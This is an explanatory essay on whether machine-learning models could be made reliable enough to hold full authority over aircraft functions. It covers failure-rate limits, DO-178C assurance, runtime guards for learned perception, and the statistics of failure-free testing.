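# Can Machine Learning Be Made Reliable Enough to Control Aircraft?

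## What dependability means in avionics, and what full authority adds

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems: the computers, sensors and data links that move its control surfaces, run its engines, find its position and inform its crew. Engineers use "dependability" to cover the qualities that let people rely on such systems, chiefly safety, reliability and security. In conventional avionics, people write the software as explicit rules. Machine learning instead fits a program's behaviour to examples, and it can handle tasks that hand-written rules handle badly, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Whether such software could control an airliner with nothing else able to correct its mistakes in time depends first on the standard it would have to meet. Civil aviation set that standard decades ago at about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

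### How rare a failure must be

Regulators accept that equipment fails, but they limit how often a failure may happen according to how bad its effects would be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sorts these effects into five classes. The table is based on the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large civil aircraft. Each probability applies to one "failure condition", meaning an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, whatever faults caused it. The last column gives the Design Assurance Level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must produce any software that could cause a failure condition of that class.

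| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10^-3 or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 10^-5 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10^-7 or less | B |
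| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10^-9 or less | A |

The legal definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* are qualitative. An extremely improbable failure condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. The numerical limits come from FAA guidance, where they serve as aids to engineering judgment. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures.

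To get from the words to the figure, Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, started from the life of a fleet. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10^7 flight hours

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 critical systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, or 100 in all. If the fleet is to get through its 10^7 hours without a catastrophe, the budget for all the conditions together is about 10^-7 per hour, and the share of each is:

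10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

British regulators had reached the same figure from accident rates. When they certified Concorde, according to the FAA, they put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That again gives 10^-7 per flight hour, which they divided among 100 failure conditions to get 10^-9 for each. The two derivations agree partly because both assume there are 100 failure conditions rather than counting them.

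The numerical limit leaves less margin than "not expected" suggests. If all 100 conditions sat exactly at the limit, each would have about a 1 percent chance of occurring over the fleet's life. Together they would cause one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. Fleets have also grown. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the life of a modern type at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes. At the upper end, one condition at exactly 10^-9 per hour would probably occur once or twice, so the verbal requirement is stricter than the number for the most successful aircraft.

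Besides requiring a low probability of catastrophic failure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one element will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A lone computer running a learned model would break the single-failure rule however good the model was, because the computer itself can fail. Running copies of the model on several computers would protect against the failure of one computer, but every copy would have the same learned errors.

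### How conventional flight software earns its approval

Mechanical parts wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from service records. Software instead fails when a flight produces a combination of circumstances that its developers got wrong, and every copy fails the same way in those circumstances. Testing alone cannot practically show that such failures occur less than once in 10^9 hours, because that would take about 115,000 years of operation by Bloomfield and Rushby's figures. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and it accepts evidence about how the developers worked and what they checked.

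For software, the accepted route is DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, which determines the DAL. They then write requirements, refine these into more detailed ones, and write code to match. Throughout, they record links between requirements, code and tests, so that a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to its code and tests.

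At Level A, developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's logic their tests have exercised, using a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. If a program permits reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the lever is back, the tests must show each of those conditions changing the outcome by itself. This takes three cases: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. Developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that they can therefore reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branching, and that any code no requirement calls for shows up as code no test reaches.

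DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. The tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but Level A adds only two objectives. The larger change is that someone other than the author must verify 30 of the objectives at Level A, compared with 18 at Level B.

The failure classes come with rates, but the objectives all concern correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should imply a lower failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum. The answer he favours relies on the possibility that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it flies. Let *p* be the probability that a program has some dangerous fault, and *q* the probability per hour that a program with such a fault fails. The probability of failure per hour is then *p* ×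 *q*, and the extra work at higher levels lowers *p*. With 95 percent confidence that no such fault remains, *p* is 0.05, so tests and service experience must still show that *q* is no more than 2 × 10^-8 for the product to reach 10^-9.

The safety record of avionics software is good but hard to interpret. In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. He gave part of the credit to factors outside the standard, such as careful accident investigation, experienced companies, and aircraft designs that change slowly from one generation to the next. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a false sensor reading. Bloomfield and Rushby class this as a system failure, in which the parts can meet their requirements while the requirements themselves,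 or the interactions between parts, are wrong. Making code traceable to its requirements doesn't protect against such failures. Rushby calls software perfect only if it does what it should have been required to do, even where the written requirements are wrong.

### Full authority

The standard example of full authority is the full-authority digital engine control, or FADEC, a computer system between the pilot's thrust lever and the engine. The pilot requests thrust with the lever, and the computer sets the fuel flow. The FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) defines the electronic unit as having "full-range authority over the engine power or thrust". According to *Full Authority Digital Engine Control (FADEC)* (2022), from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, a true FADEC has no manual override.

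Engineers reached this arrangement in steps. Until the late 1970s, most electronic engine controls only kept the engine within its temperature, speed and pressure limits. The 1973 oil crisis created demand for more efficient engines, and two digital full-authority systems flew on an experimental Boeing 747 in 1980. The FAA's list of control types includes the successive stages, from a mechanical control with a limited-authority electronic supervisor, through a full-authority electronic channel with a mechanical backup, to a pair of full-authority channels with no backup.

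In the strict sense, a component has full authority when it commands the whole range of a function and nothing else can correct it in time. Below, the term has this sense unless qualified. A computer with a mechanical backup has full authority only in a looser sense, because it commands the whole range but the backup can take over. A pair of identical channels has full authority in the strict sense with respect to design mistakes, because both channels contain the same mistake, and the FAA does not count the second channel as a backup. European regulators have the same concern about faults shared between engines. EASA's *AMC 20-3B Certification of Engines Equipped with Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2020) includes hidden faults in control software among the causes that could affect more than one engine at once.

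The 10^-9 requirement comes from the severity of a failure, not from full authority alone. For electronic controls on piston engines, the FAA's criteria allow up to 45 losses of power control per million hours, because a pilot can often survive one. Events that could destroy the aircraft, such as an uncontrolled fire, must stay below 0.001 per million hours for each subsystem, which is 10^-9 per hour. The demanding case for machine learning is a function where a wrong command destroys the aircraft and nobody can override it.

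An advisory system, such as a ground-proximity warning system, alerts the crew but has no authority over the controls. According to Rushby, modern ground-proximity warning has largely eliminated a kind of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths. If the system fails to warn them, the pilots still have their eyes and instruments. A limited-range autopilot can move the controls, but only up to a set distance or speed, and the pilot can overpower it or switch it off.

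The words "in time" are an important part of the definition. When a manufacturer relies on the crew to step in when a system fails, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the crew will get a warning, recognise it, and have a reasonable chance of acting soon enough. The crew may have a minute to do this after an autopilot error at cruising altitude, but no usable time after the same error a few metres above the runway. In the second case, the autopilot has full authority in practice, even if the crew has a switch to turn it off.

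### Training, weights and frozen models

A learned model is a formula, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be millions or billions. To train a model that locates runways, engineers show it a picture for which they know the right answer. A "loss function" expresses the model's error as a number, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that number. They repeat this many times over the whole collection of pictures. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training pictures does not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

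A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. The model that flies is therefore the one the engineers tested, and it will treat the same input the same way each time, provided that the surrounding software and hardware do too. A model that kept learning in flight would have neither property. But freezing also preserves the model's mistakes, and it does not make the model reviewable in the way DO-178C assumes, by tracing each line of code to a requirement. No single weight has a requirement behind it, and the standards bodies have only begun to work out what should replace that link.

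### Reliability, safety and assurance

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its users require of it, over a stated time or number of demands. A train that breaks down every week is unreliable, but it may still be safe, because safety concerns harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give a failed train that comes to a halt as their example of a safe failure. An airliner on final approach cannot stop when something fails. For a function with full authority over the flight path, reliability and safety are therefore nearly the same property, which is unusual among machines.

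Assurance is justified confidence that failures stay below a stated bound. Suppose there are two identical copies of a flight-control program, one with its complete DO-178C records and one found on an unlabelled disk. They are equally reliable, but only the first has any assurance, so only the first could be used to fly passengers. Similarly, a learned model might already be reliable enough for some critical task without anyone having enough evidence to justify believing that it is.

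### The size of the gap

The National Academies committee illustrated the gap with ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph and an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. Critical subsystems must have failure rates below 10^-9, and the committee judged the difference "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, the engineer George Pappas, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, whereas safety-critical work needs 99.9999999 percent. The committee's own report gives this last figure with one nine too many. Taken at face value, Pappas's figures mean that errors would have to become 30 to 50 million times rarer.

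That factor gives only a sense of scale, because one figure is in errors per picture and the other is in failures per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. At a 5 percent error rate, the model would misread 1,800 of them, but a single misread frame among good ones need not disturb the aircraft. A model that only has to find runways in specified weather and light might also do far better than one that must name any object in any photograph. Pappas told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain until they get the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to cover every environment.

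The gap can be wider in some conditions because 97 percent accuracy is an average. The errors may all fall in one situation, such as a low sun behind the runway, where the model would be wrong in frame after frame. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that this is why safety-critical work depends on worst-case performance. For now, the committee members propose surrounding the model with safety filters and a more reliable backup. But if a filter can overrule the model in time to prevent harm, the model no longer has full authority in the strict sense.

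## The argument that only a more reliable model can be given full authority

If nothing can overrule a learned model in time to prevent harm, it seems to follow that the model itself must be as reliable as the aviation standard requires. In steps, the argument is:

1. Under full authority, nothing corrects the model in time.
2. The system therefore fails at least as often as the model makes a dangerous error.
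3. The function must meet the avionics limit, which for a catastrophic failure condition is about 10^-9 per flight hour.
4. No monitor, fallback or pilot can make up for a model that falls short of the limit.
5. So the model itself must meet the limit.

This argument is a reconstruction, since several authors argue for parts of it but none states the whole. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. They compared ways of combining a learned function with other components. In the simplest, a "single channel", the learned function acts alone and must meet every safety requirement of the job it does. They doubted that current machine learning could meet the requirements for safety-critical systems, and thought a single channel might be acceptable only where the requirements are minimal.

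How much each premise matters depends on the sense of full authority. Suppose the model makes dangerous errors at a rate of *m* per flight hour, and something else corrects a share *c* of them in time. The function then fails at a rate of at least:

*m* × (1 − *c*)

In the strict sense of full authority, *c* is zero by definition, so the model's own rate of dangerous errors must be 10^-9 or less. The conclusion then follows almost from the definition alone, without premise 4. In the looser sense, a guard may override the model, so *c* can be greater than zero. If a guard caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, the model could make a thousand times as many and still meet the requirement. To reach the conclusion in this sense, one has to show that no such guard is available.

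### Dangerous errors and wrong answers

Premise 2 holds only if a "dangerous error" is one that would cause the failure. A vision model's error rate on single images is a different quantity and can be much higher.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked out the relation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera supplies a neural network with 12 pictures as the aircraft nears the sign. Ordinary software then confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them. The safety assessment allows the component to miss the sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of pictures, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of 7 or more misses is:

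Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12 − *i*) ≈ 5 × 10^-5

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* pictures are misses. A network that is wrong on about a tenth of its pictures therefore beats the target by a factor of four. By the same formula, cutting the misses to 2 percent would lower the failure rate to about 10^-9 per taxi operation.

That would be a remarkably easy way to meet the standard for catastrophic failures, but it works only if the misses are independent. The network is frozen, so its misses vary only with what the camera sees, and 12 pictures taken in quick succession are much alike. A dirty sign or a low sun could spoil all of them. If misses always came together, a network with a 2 percent miss rate would miss one sign in 50. Pai's target was also easy, because the pilot is already looking out for the signs and losing the warning counts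 only as a minor failure.

So premise 2 still holds, as long as engineers count the errors left after any such filtering, and count them per hour or per operation instead of per picture.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the job. It holds for landing an airliner full of passengers, but engineers can sometimes avoid the 10^-9 limit by changing the job so that failure does less harm or the hard part disappears. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which no longer needs sophisticated perception if it runs on an isolated track. Engineers can't expect a lower standard just because the software is learned. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, the European regulator EASA (2026) ruled out lowering safety expectations for AI.

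### Can a pilot make up the shortfall?

Pilots have often made up for automation failures. Goodloe's slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, list human intervention and hardware interlocks among the things that kept software-controlled systems safe in the past.

But a pilot needs warning and time to take over. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby objects that current automation disengages when flying gets difficult and leaves the pilot in control without notice, whereas a human pilot handing over to another at least says "your airplane". One of Rushby's examples is Air France 447, the airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009. Its crew took over in a situation where, in Rushby's view, there was no truly safe way to fly. EASA similarly warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

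Some planned operations would remove the pilot altogether. EASA's highest level of AI use, Level 3, covers automation with limited or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance for comment that explores this level, including operations where the human is remote or absent. Level 3 is not full authority in the strict sense, because an automatic guard could remain on board.

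### What an automatic guard can check

Whether an automatic guard could help depends on what it has to check. Goodloe divides the uses of machine learning into two classes:

- **Tasks that conventional code could also do.** Engineers choose a learned version because it is cheaper or performs better. Fuel management and collision avoidance are examples.
- **Tasks specified only by data.** Nobody knows how to write the program conventionally, and the only specification is a large collection of examples. Recognising objects in camera images is the usual case.

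Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains the difference using what he calls an actionable specification, a statement precise enough to separate right behaviour from wrong. It has the form "if condition ψ holds when the program starts, requirement φ must hold when it finishes." A geofence, a stated volume of airspace that an aircraft must not leave, provides such a requirement. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Both work regardless of how the learned controller chose its path. Premise 4 is therefore false for the hazard of leaving the permitted airspace.

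A guard cannot check in the same way whether a classifier has correctly identified a bluebird, because nobody can write down what makes a picture show a bluebird. Goodloe concludes that runtime assurance, which checks a system during operation and keeps a safe alternative ready, is not effective for tasks specified only by data.

Researchers have found a few precise properties that they can check even for image classifiers. The most popular is local robustness, which means that small changes to a picture do not change its label. But a network can be robust and still give a picture the wrong label, along with every slightly changed version of it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that safety depends on accurate perception, which robustness doesn't establish.

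Many aircraft functions combine a part that can be checked with one that can't. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a system's picture of its surroundings from the actions it plans from that picture. Conventional software can often check the actions, for instance by confirming that a planned path stays clear of every known obstacle. But if perception has missed a vehicle on the runway, the check will pass because the vehicle isn't among the known obstacles. They write that for perception itself, "we have no independent knowledge of the world" to check against.

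Engineers can add a second learned component to watch the first, but then they need a reason to trust the second. The National Academies committee considered detectors meant to raise an alarm when a model's input is unfamiliar. A neural network learns only the features that its training task requires, so a new kind of object can pass as familiar if it differs from the old ones in some respect that never varied in training. Detectors that check whether the aircraft is still within its operational design domain have a similar weakness if they depend on learned vision. Fenn and colleagues call this a circularity, because engineers need assured perception to assure perception.

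Experiments with drones partly supported these doubts. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) compared several monitors for a learned system that picks emergency landing sites, and concluded that existing monitors were not robust enough to ensure safety. Some did well on measures of the monitor alone but added little to the safety of the whole system.

A guard for a catastrophic function would also have to meet a demanding standard itself. NASA guidance requires a runtime-assurance scheme to be trusted before anyone deploys it. Fenn and colleagues worked out what current practice would require if the guard had to meet DAL A:

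- The learned function must itself reach at least DAL C.
- The guard must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may disable the guard.

They thought engineers could probably isolate the guard to keep it from being disabled, but they were unsure about the other two conditions. There has been some progress on DAL C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with existing processes up to DAL C for a few applications, including the classification of runway signs. For perception, detecting every failure is still the harder condition to meet.

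Premise 4 is therefore strong for perception but not absolute. Some perception tasks can be partly checked against another source of knowledge. If satellite navigation and a surveyed map fix a runway's position to within a few metres, a guard could reject a camera-based estimate that is 100 metres off. But it couldn't detect whether the camera had missed a vehicle on the runway. Goodloe allows for cases like this, in which engineers cannot specify the learned component but can use other parts of the system to specify safe operation.

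A guard may also have an easier task than the model. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never worked out where she was going. Rushby argued in the slides that "checking is much easier than doing", and that monitors that only checked whether the way was clear would surely have prevented the crash.

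The later report with Bloomfield gives a more cautious assessment. Emergency braking deals with collisions ahead, but one US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Braking is a crude response to many of these, and it isn't available to aircraft in flight.

### Do missing specifications rule out ultra-high reliability?

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that engineers can sometimes build conventional systems with ultra-high reliability because specifications and requirements are available. They consider this unlikely for learned models, which lack specifications and come out of a complex learning process. If they are right, the argument for a more reliable model sets a requirement that learned models are unlikely to meet.

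Their claim applies only to tasks specified by data alone, because they assume that people turn to machine learning in safety-critical work when they cannot program the function. For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues had a specification, a large table that gives the right advice for every combination of positions and headings on a grid. They trained networks to reproduce the table, and the best designs got at least 97 percent of the entries right. This is about the accuracy that Pappas, the chair of the National Academies committee, called far too low for safety-critical work. But the table let the researchers find every mistake and store the correct answers separately, so the combined system is right at every point on the grid.

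Without a specification, no one can check that a model is right in every case. But even for perception, a model without a specification is not necessarily unreliable. Pilots recognise runways very well without being able to define a runway.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any learned model for a real-world task could be perfect, or even "possibly perfect", because failures of such models are so easy to find. Rushby's account of conventional software relied on possible perfection. If engineers are 95 percent confident that the software is perfect, their tests only have to show a failure rate 20 times higher than the one required. With a learned model, engineers would be sure that faults exist, so they would lose this factor of 20 and have to show a failure rate of 10^-9 directly.

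There is also a limit to what a better model can achieve. Bensalem and colleagues divide a model's error on new inputs into three parts:

total error = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

Estimation error arises when training does not find the best weights for the chosen type of network. Approximation error arises when even the best network of that type is less accurate than the best possible classifier. Bayes error arises when the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. If fog completely hides a runway in an image, even the best possible model can only guess. Better sensors or a narrower operational design domain would help, but further training would not. Calling only for a more reliable model is therefore too narrow, because the model may need better information before it can become more reliable.

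### Guarding the model or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to these problems. In the **dependability perspective**, which they favour, engineers place little trust in the learned model and guard it with simpler components, at least one of which is built and assured conventionally. In the **trustworthiness perspective**, engineers try to assure the model itself through careful training, testing, analysis and restrictions on what it may do.

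Their argument for guarding the model starts with terms from the field of dependable systems. A fault is a defect, such as a design mistake. It can produce an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, and the error can lead to a failure. Fault avoidance means keeping faults out of the system, and fault tolerance means stopping errors before they cause failures.

Conventional flight software relies mainly on fault avoidance, which requires engineers to understand the software well enough to show that it will behave properly in all circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for learned components. Developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, and they have no strong method to guarantee that a model which handles its training examples will also handle similar cases. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts,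 but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding that assurance needs. Since testing alone cannot support a figure like 10^-9 either, they turn to fault tolerance.

The best argument for the dependability perspective is that it needs only weak assumptions about the model. If a conventional guard can keep an aircraft inside its geofence, the claim that the aircraft will stay there doesn't depend on how good the learned controller is. Engineers have done something similar when using commercial software of uncertain origin inside critical systems. The approach is weakest on perception, where a guard without machine learning may be too crude to be acceptable, while a guard that uses learned perception is hard to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between the two.

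The best argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that if nothing independent can check what the model perceives, safety has to come from the model itself. The National Academies committee, despite its interest in filters and backups, concluded that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the conditions they are meant for. Current training methods tend to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. In its framework, EASA also asks for evidence about the model and its data.

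Some recent work tries to supply the missing understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) studies the inner workings of a neural network that locates key points on a runway. It does so because good results on test pictures cannot show whether a network has learned something general or a misleading shortcut. The National Academies committee gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

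Nobody has yet applied this approach to systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The AI trustworthiness rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 exclude such systems, according to 120magl's drone article *Future Trends in UAS Technology*. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that advocates of trustworthy models often fail to assess realistically the potential harm and the level of confidence the application needs.

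The disagreement does not refute the original argument, because engineers who take the dependability perspective avoid giving an unreliable model full authority in the strict sense. They do not claim that it could hold that authority safely. Anyone who wants to give a model full authority still has to seek assurance of the model itself, however difficult that is. Many designs will fall between these two approaches, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect some guards to use learned perception and to have simpler guards behind them.

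### What a reliable model would leave unsolved

A model could meet the limit and still have learned the wrong task, just as conventional software can meet a wrong requirement. For a learned model, much of the requirement is implicit in the labels people attach to the training pictures. If they labelled every closed runway as "runway", a perfectly reliable model would identify closed runways as places to land, and a test set labelled by the same rule would show no errors.

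The other difficulty is that a model may meet the limit without anyone being able to show it. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails or to demonstrate its assurance. They knew of one team that claimed in 2020 to have determined failure rates for a safety-critical aviation application, but the team had withheld important parts of its method, so outsiders had no good way to check its figures.

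Publishing the method would help, but some assumptions would remain untested. The National Academies committee notes that the case for a learned component assumes its training data covers every important way in which new situations will vary. The committee concludes that nobody can check this before the system goes into service.

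## The error rate a model would need, and the testing that could show it

The aviation limit is set per hour of flight, but a learned model's errors occur in individual outputs. To test a model against the limit, engineers have to convert it into an error rate per output, then work out how much error-free running would demonstrate that rate.

### From flight hours to decisions

Take a camera model that reports the position of a runway 10 times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If every wrong report caused a catastrophe, the limit for each report would be:

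10^-9 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-14

The error rate of a model that is wrong on 3 percent of pictures would have to fall about a trillionfold to reach this level, far more than Pappas's figures implied.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same conversion for conventional flight software, using the formula:

*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ (*K* × *t*)

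Here *P* is the permitted chance of failure over a flight of *t* hours, *K* is the number of inputs per hour, and *p* is the resulting limit per input. They allowed a chance of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour, and got *p* = 2.8 × 10^-15.

Both figures assume that the model runs throughout the flight and that every error is fatal. Real designs can relax the first assumption by using the model for only part of the flight. Suppose an aircraft uses it only in the last two minutes of a 90-minute flight. The FAA's limit is an average over the flight, so it allows a failure probability of 1.5 × 10^-9 per flight. The model processes 1,200 pictures in the two minutes, so the limit for each picture is about 1.3 × 10^-12, some 45 times higher than if the model ran throughout the flight.

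The permitted error rate can rise much further when a failure is classed as less severe. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) works through an illustrative safety analysis of a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft. It classes a missed runway as a major failure and requires a probability of no more than 10^-4 per approach. Spread over 1,200 pictures, that is about 8 × 10^-8 per picture.

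They could be this lenient because other parts of the aircraft can make up for a missed runway. Conventional software checks whether the corners of the detected runway make geometric sense, and the aircraft can compare the result with satellite navigation and a radio landing aid. Engineers couldn't be as lenient with a model that has full authority in the strict sense.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

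Combining successive pictures also allows a higher error rate on each one. Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft needs to detect a No Entry sign in only 6 of 12 pictures. Pai calculated that a miss rate of 12.4 percent per picture would exactly meet the target of 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation.

That calculation assumes the misses are independent, though Pai accepts that they are not. Pai defends the assumption on the grounds that it is used only to set the requirement. Engineers verifying that a network meets the requirement have to use realistic sequences of pictures, in which misses can cluster.

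A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in one taxi operation in 1,000, glare makes the network miss the sign in all 12 pictures, and that at other times it misses 10 percent of pictures independently, which alone would give a failure rate of 5 × 10^-5. The chance of missing a sign is then:

0.001 + 0.999 × (5 × 10^-5) ≈ 1.05 × 10^-3

This is five times the target. Yet the network now misses the sign in about 10.1 percent of pictures, up from 10 percent and still within the 12.4 percent limit, so engineers who counted errors picture by picture would approve it. To meet the target, such glare would have to occur in fewer than about one operation in 6,700.

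If the limit for a catastrophic failure is 10^-9 per approach, situations that make the model fail throughout an approach would have to occur in fewer than one in a billion approaches, no matter how much filtering is added. Engineers therefore need to know how often such situations arise, and 12 pictures of the same sign provide little more evidence of that than one picture would.

Errors can also persist while the model's output keeps changing. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car's software relied on cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bloomfield and Rushby list how it classified the pedestrian as the car approached her:

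| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

*Blind Spot*, an article on the official investigation, reports that the software restarted its tracking each time its classification of the pedestrian changed. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

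A filter like Pai's, which only counts detections, would have confirmed early on that something was there. But the software needed a steady classification to work out her path, and her classification changed from moment to moment, much as it would if the errors were independent. Its error about her movement therefore persisted. Engineers could have learned little about the risk of this crash from the share of wrong labels.

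### How long a failure-free test must last

The simplest evidence of a low failure rate is a long test without a failure. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of getting through *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*). Engineers extend the test until a system at the limit would have only a small chance, 1 − *C*, of passing it, where *C* is the confidence they want:

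e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

For 95 percent confidence, −ln(1 − *C*) is about 3, so a test to show a rate of 10^-9 per hour would take about 3 × 10^9 hours, or 340,000 years. For 99 percent confidence, it would take 4.6 × 10^9 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years corresponds to 10^9 hours, which gives 63 percent confidence by this formula.

Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but not by enough. Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 10,000 years to fly the required hours. A whole fleet life of 10^7 hours without a failure would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below 3 × 10^-7 per hour. Even an aircraft type that made a billion 90-minute flights would accumulate only half the hours needed.

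More modest targets are within reach. To support the 10^-4 per approach that Durand and colleagues required, engineers would need about 30,000 approaches without a missed runway. The cargo airline behind their project was flying more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on every flight could have recorded that many in about a year and a half. At the same pace, 10^-9 per approach would take over 140,000 years. (The same formula lies behind the 275 million failure-free miles that, as Strigini (2021) notes, RAND researchers calculated for self-driving cars.)

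The number of separate flights matters much more than the number of pictures. Durand and colleagues tested on 3,488 real pictures, but these came from nine flights. Nine flights without a failure would only rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 28 percent per flight. The researchers instead estimated the rate from simulated approaches. An example run, which they deliberately stopped early, gave an estimate of 5.8 × 10^-3, nearly 60 times the acceptable rate. They suggested, as one remedy, using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it did better.

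Pai's sample size comes from a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an error rate measured on a sample is likely to be from the true rate:

*N* ≥ ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*ε*^2)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates, and *δ* is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With a gap of 1.2 percentage points and a chance of one in 1,000, Pai needed 26,393 independent pictures. That is practical for a warning system that is allowed to miss a tenth of its pictures. But the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 10^-9 would require about 4 × 10^18 independent samples. For very low rates, the zero-failure formula needs far fewer samples, as long as the test produces no failures.

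A system whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit of 10^-9 per hour would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about 1.7 × 10^-11 per hour, almost 60 times lower than the limit.

### What one failure does to the test

If one failure occurs, engineers have to continue until a system at the limit would have had only a 5 percent chance of failing once or not at all:

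e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*) = 0.05

The solution is *rn* ≈ 4.7, so the test grows from 3 × 10^9 to 4.7 × 10^9 hours. A second failure would extend it to 6.3 × 10^9. An early failure also strongly suggests that the system's failure rate is far above the limit. If it happens in the first 10,000 hours, the true rate is probably closer to 10^-4 than to 10^-9.

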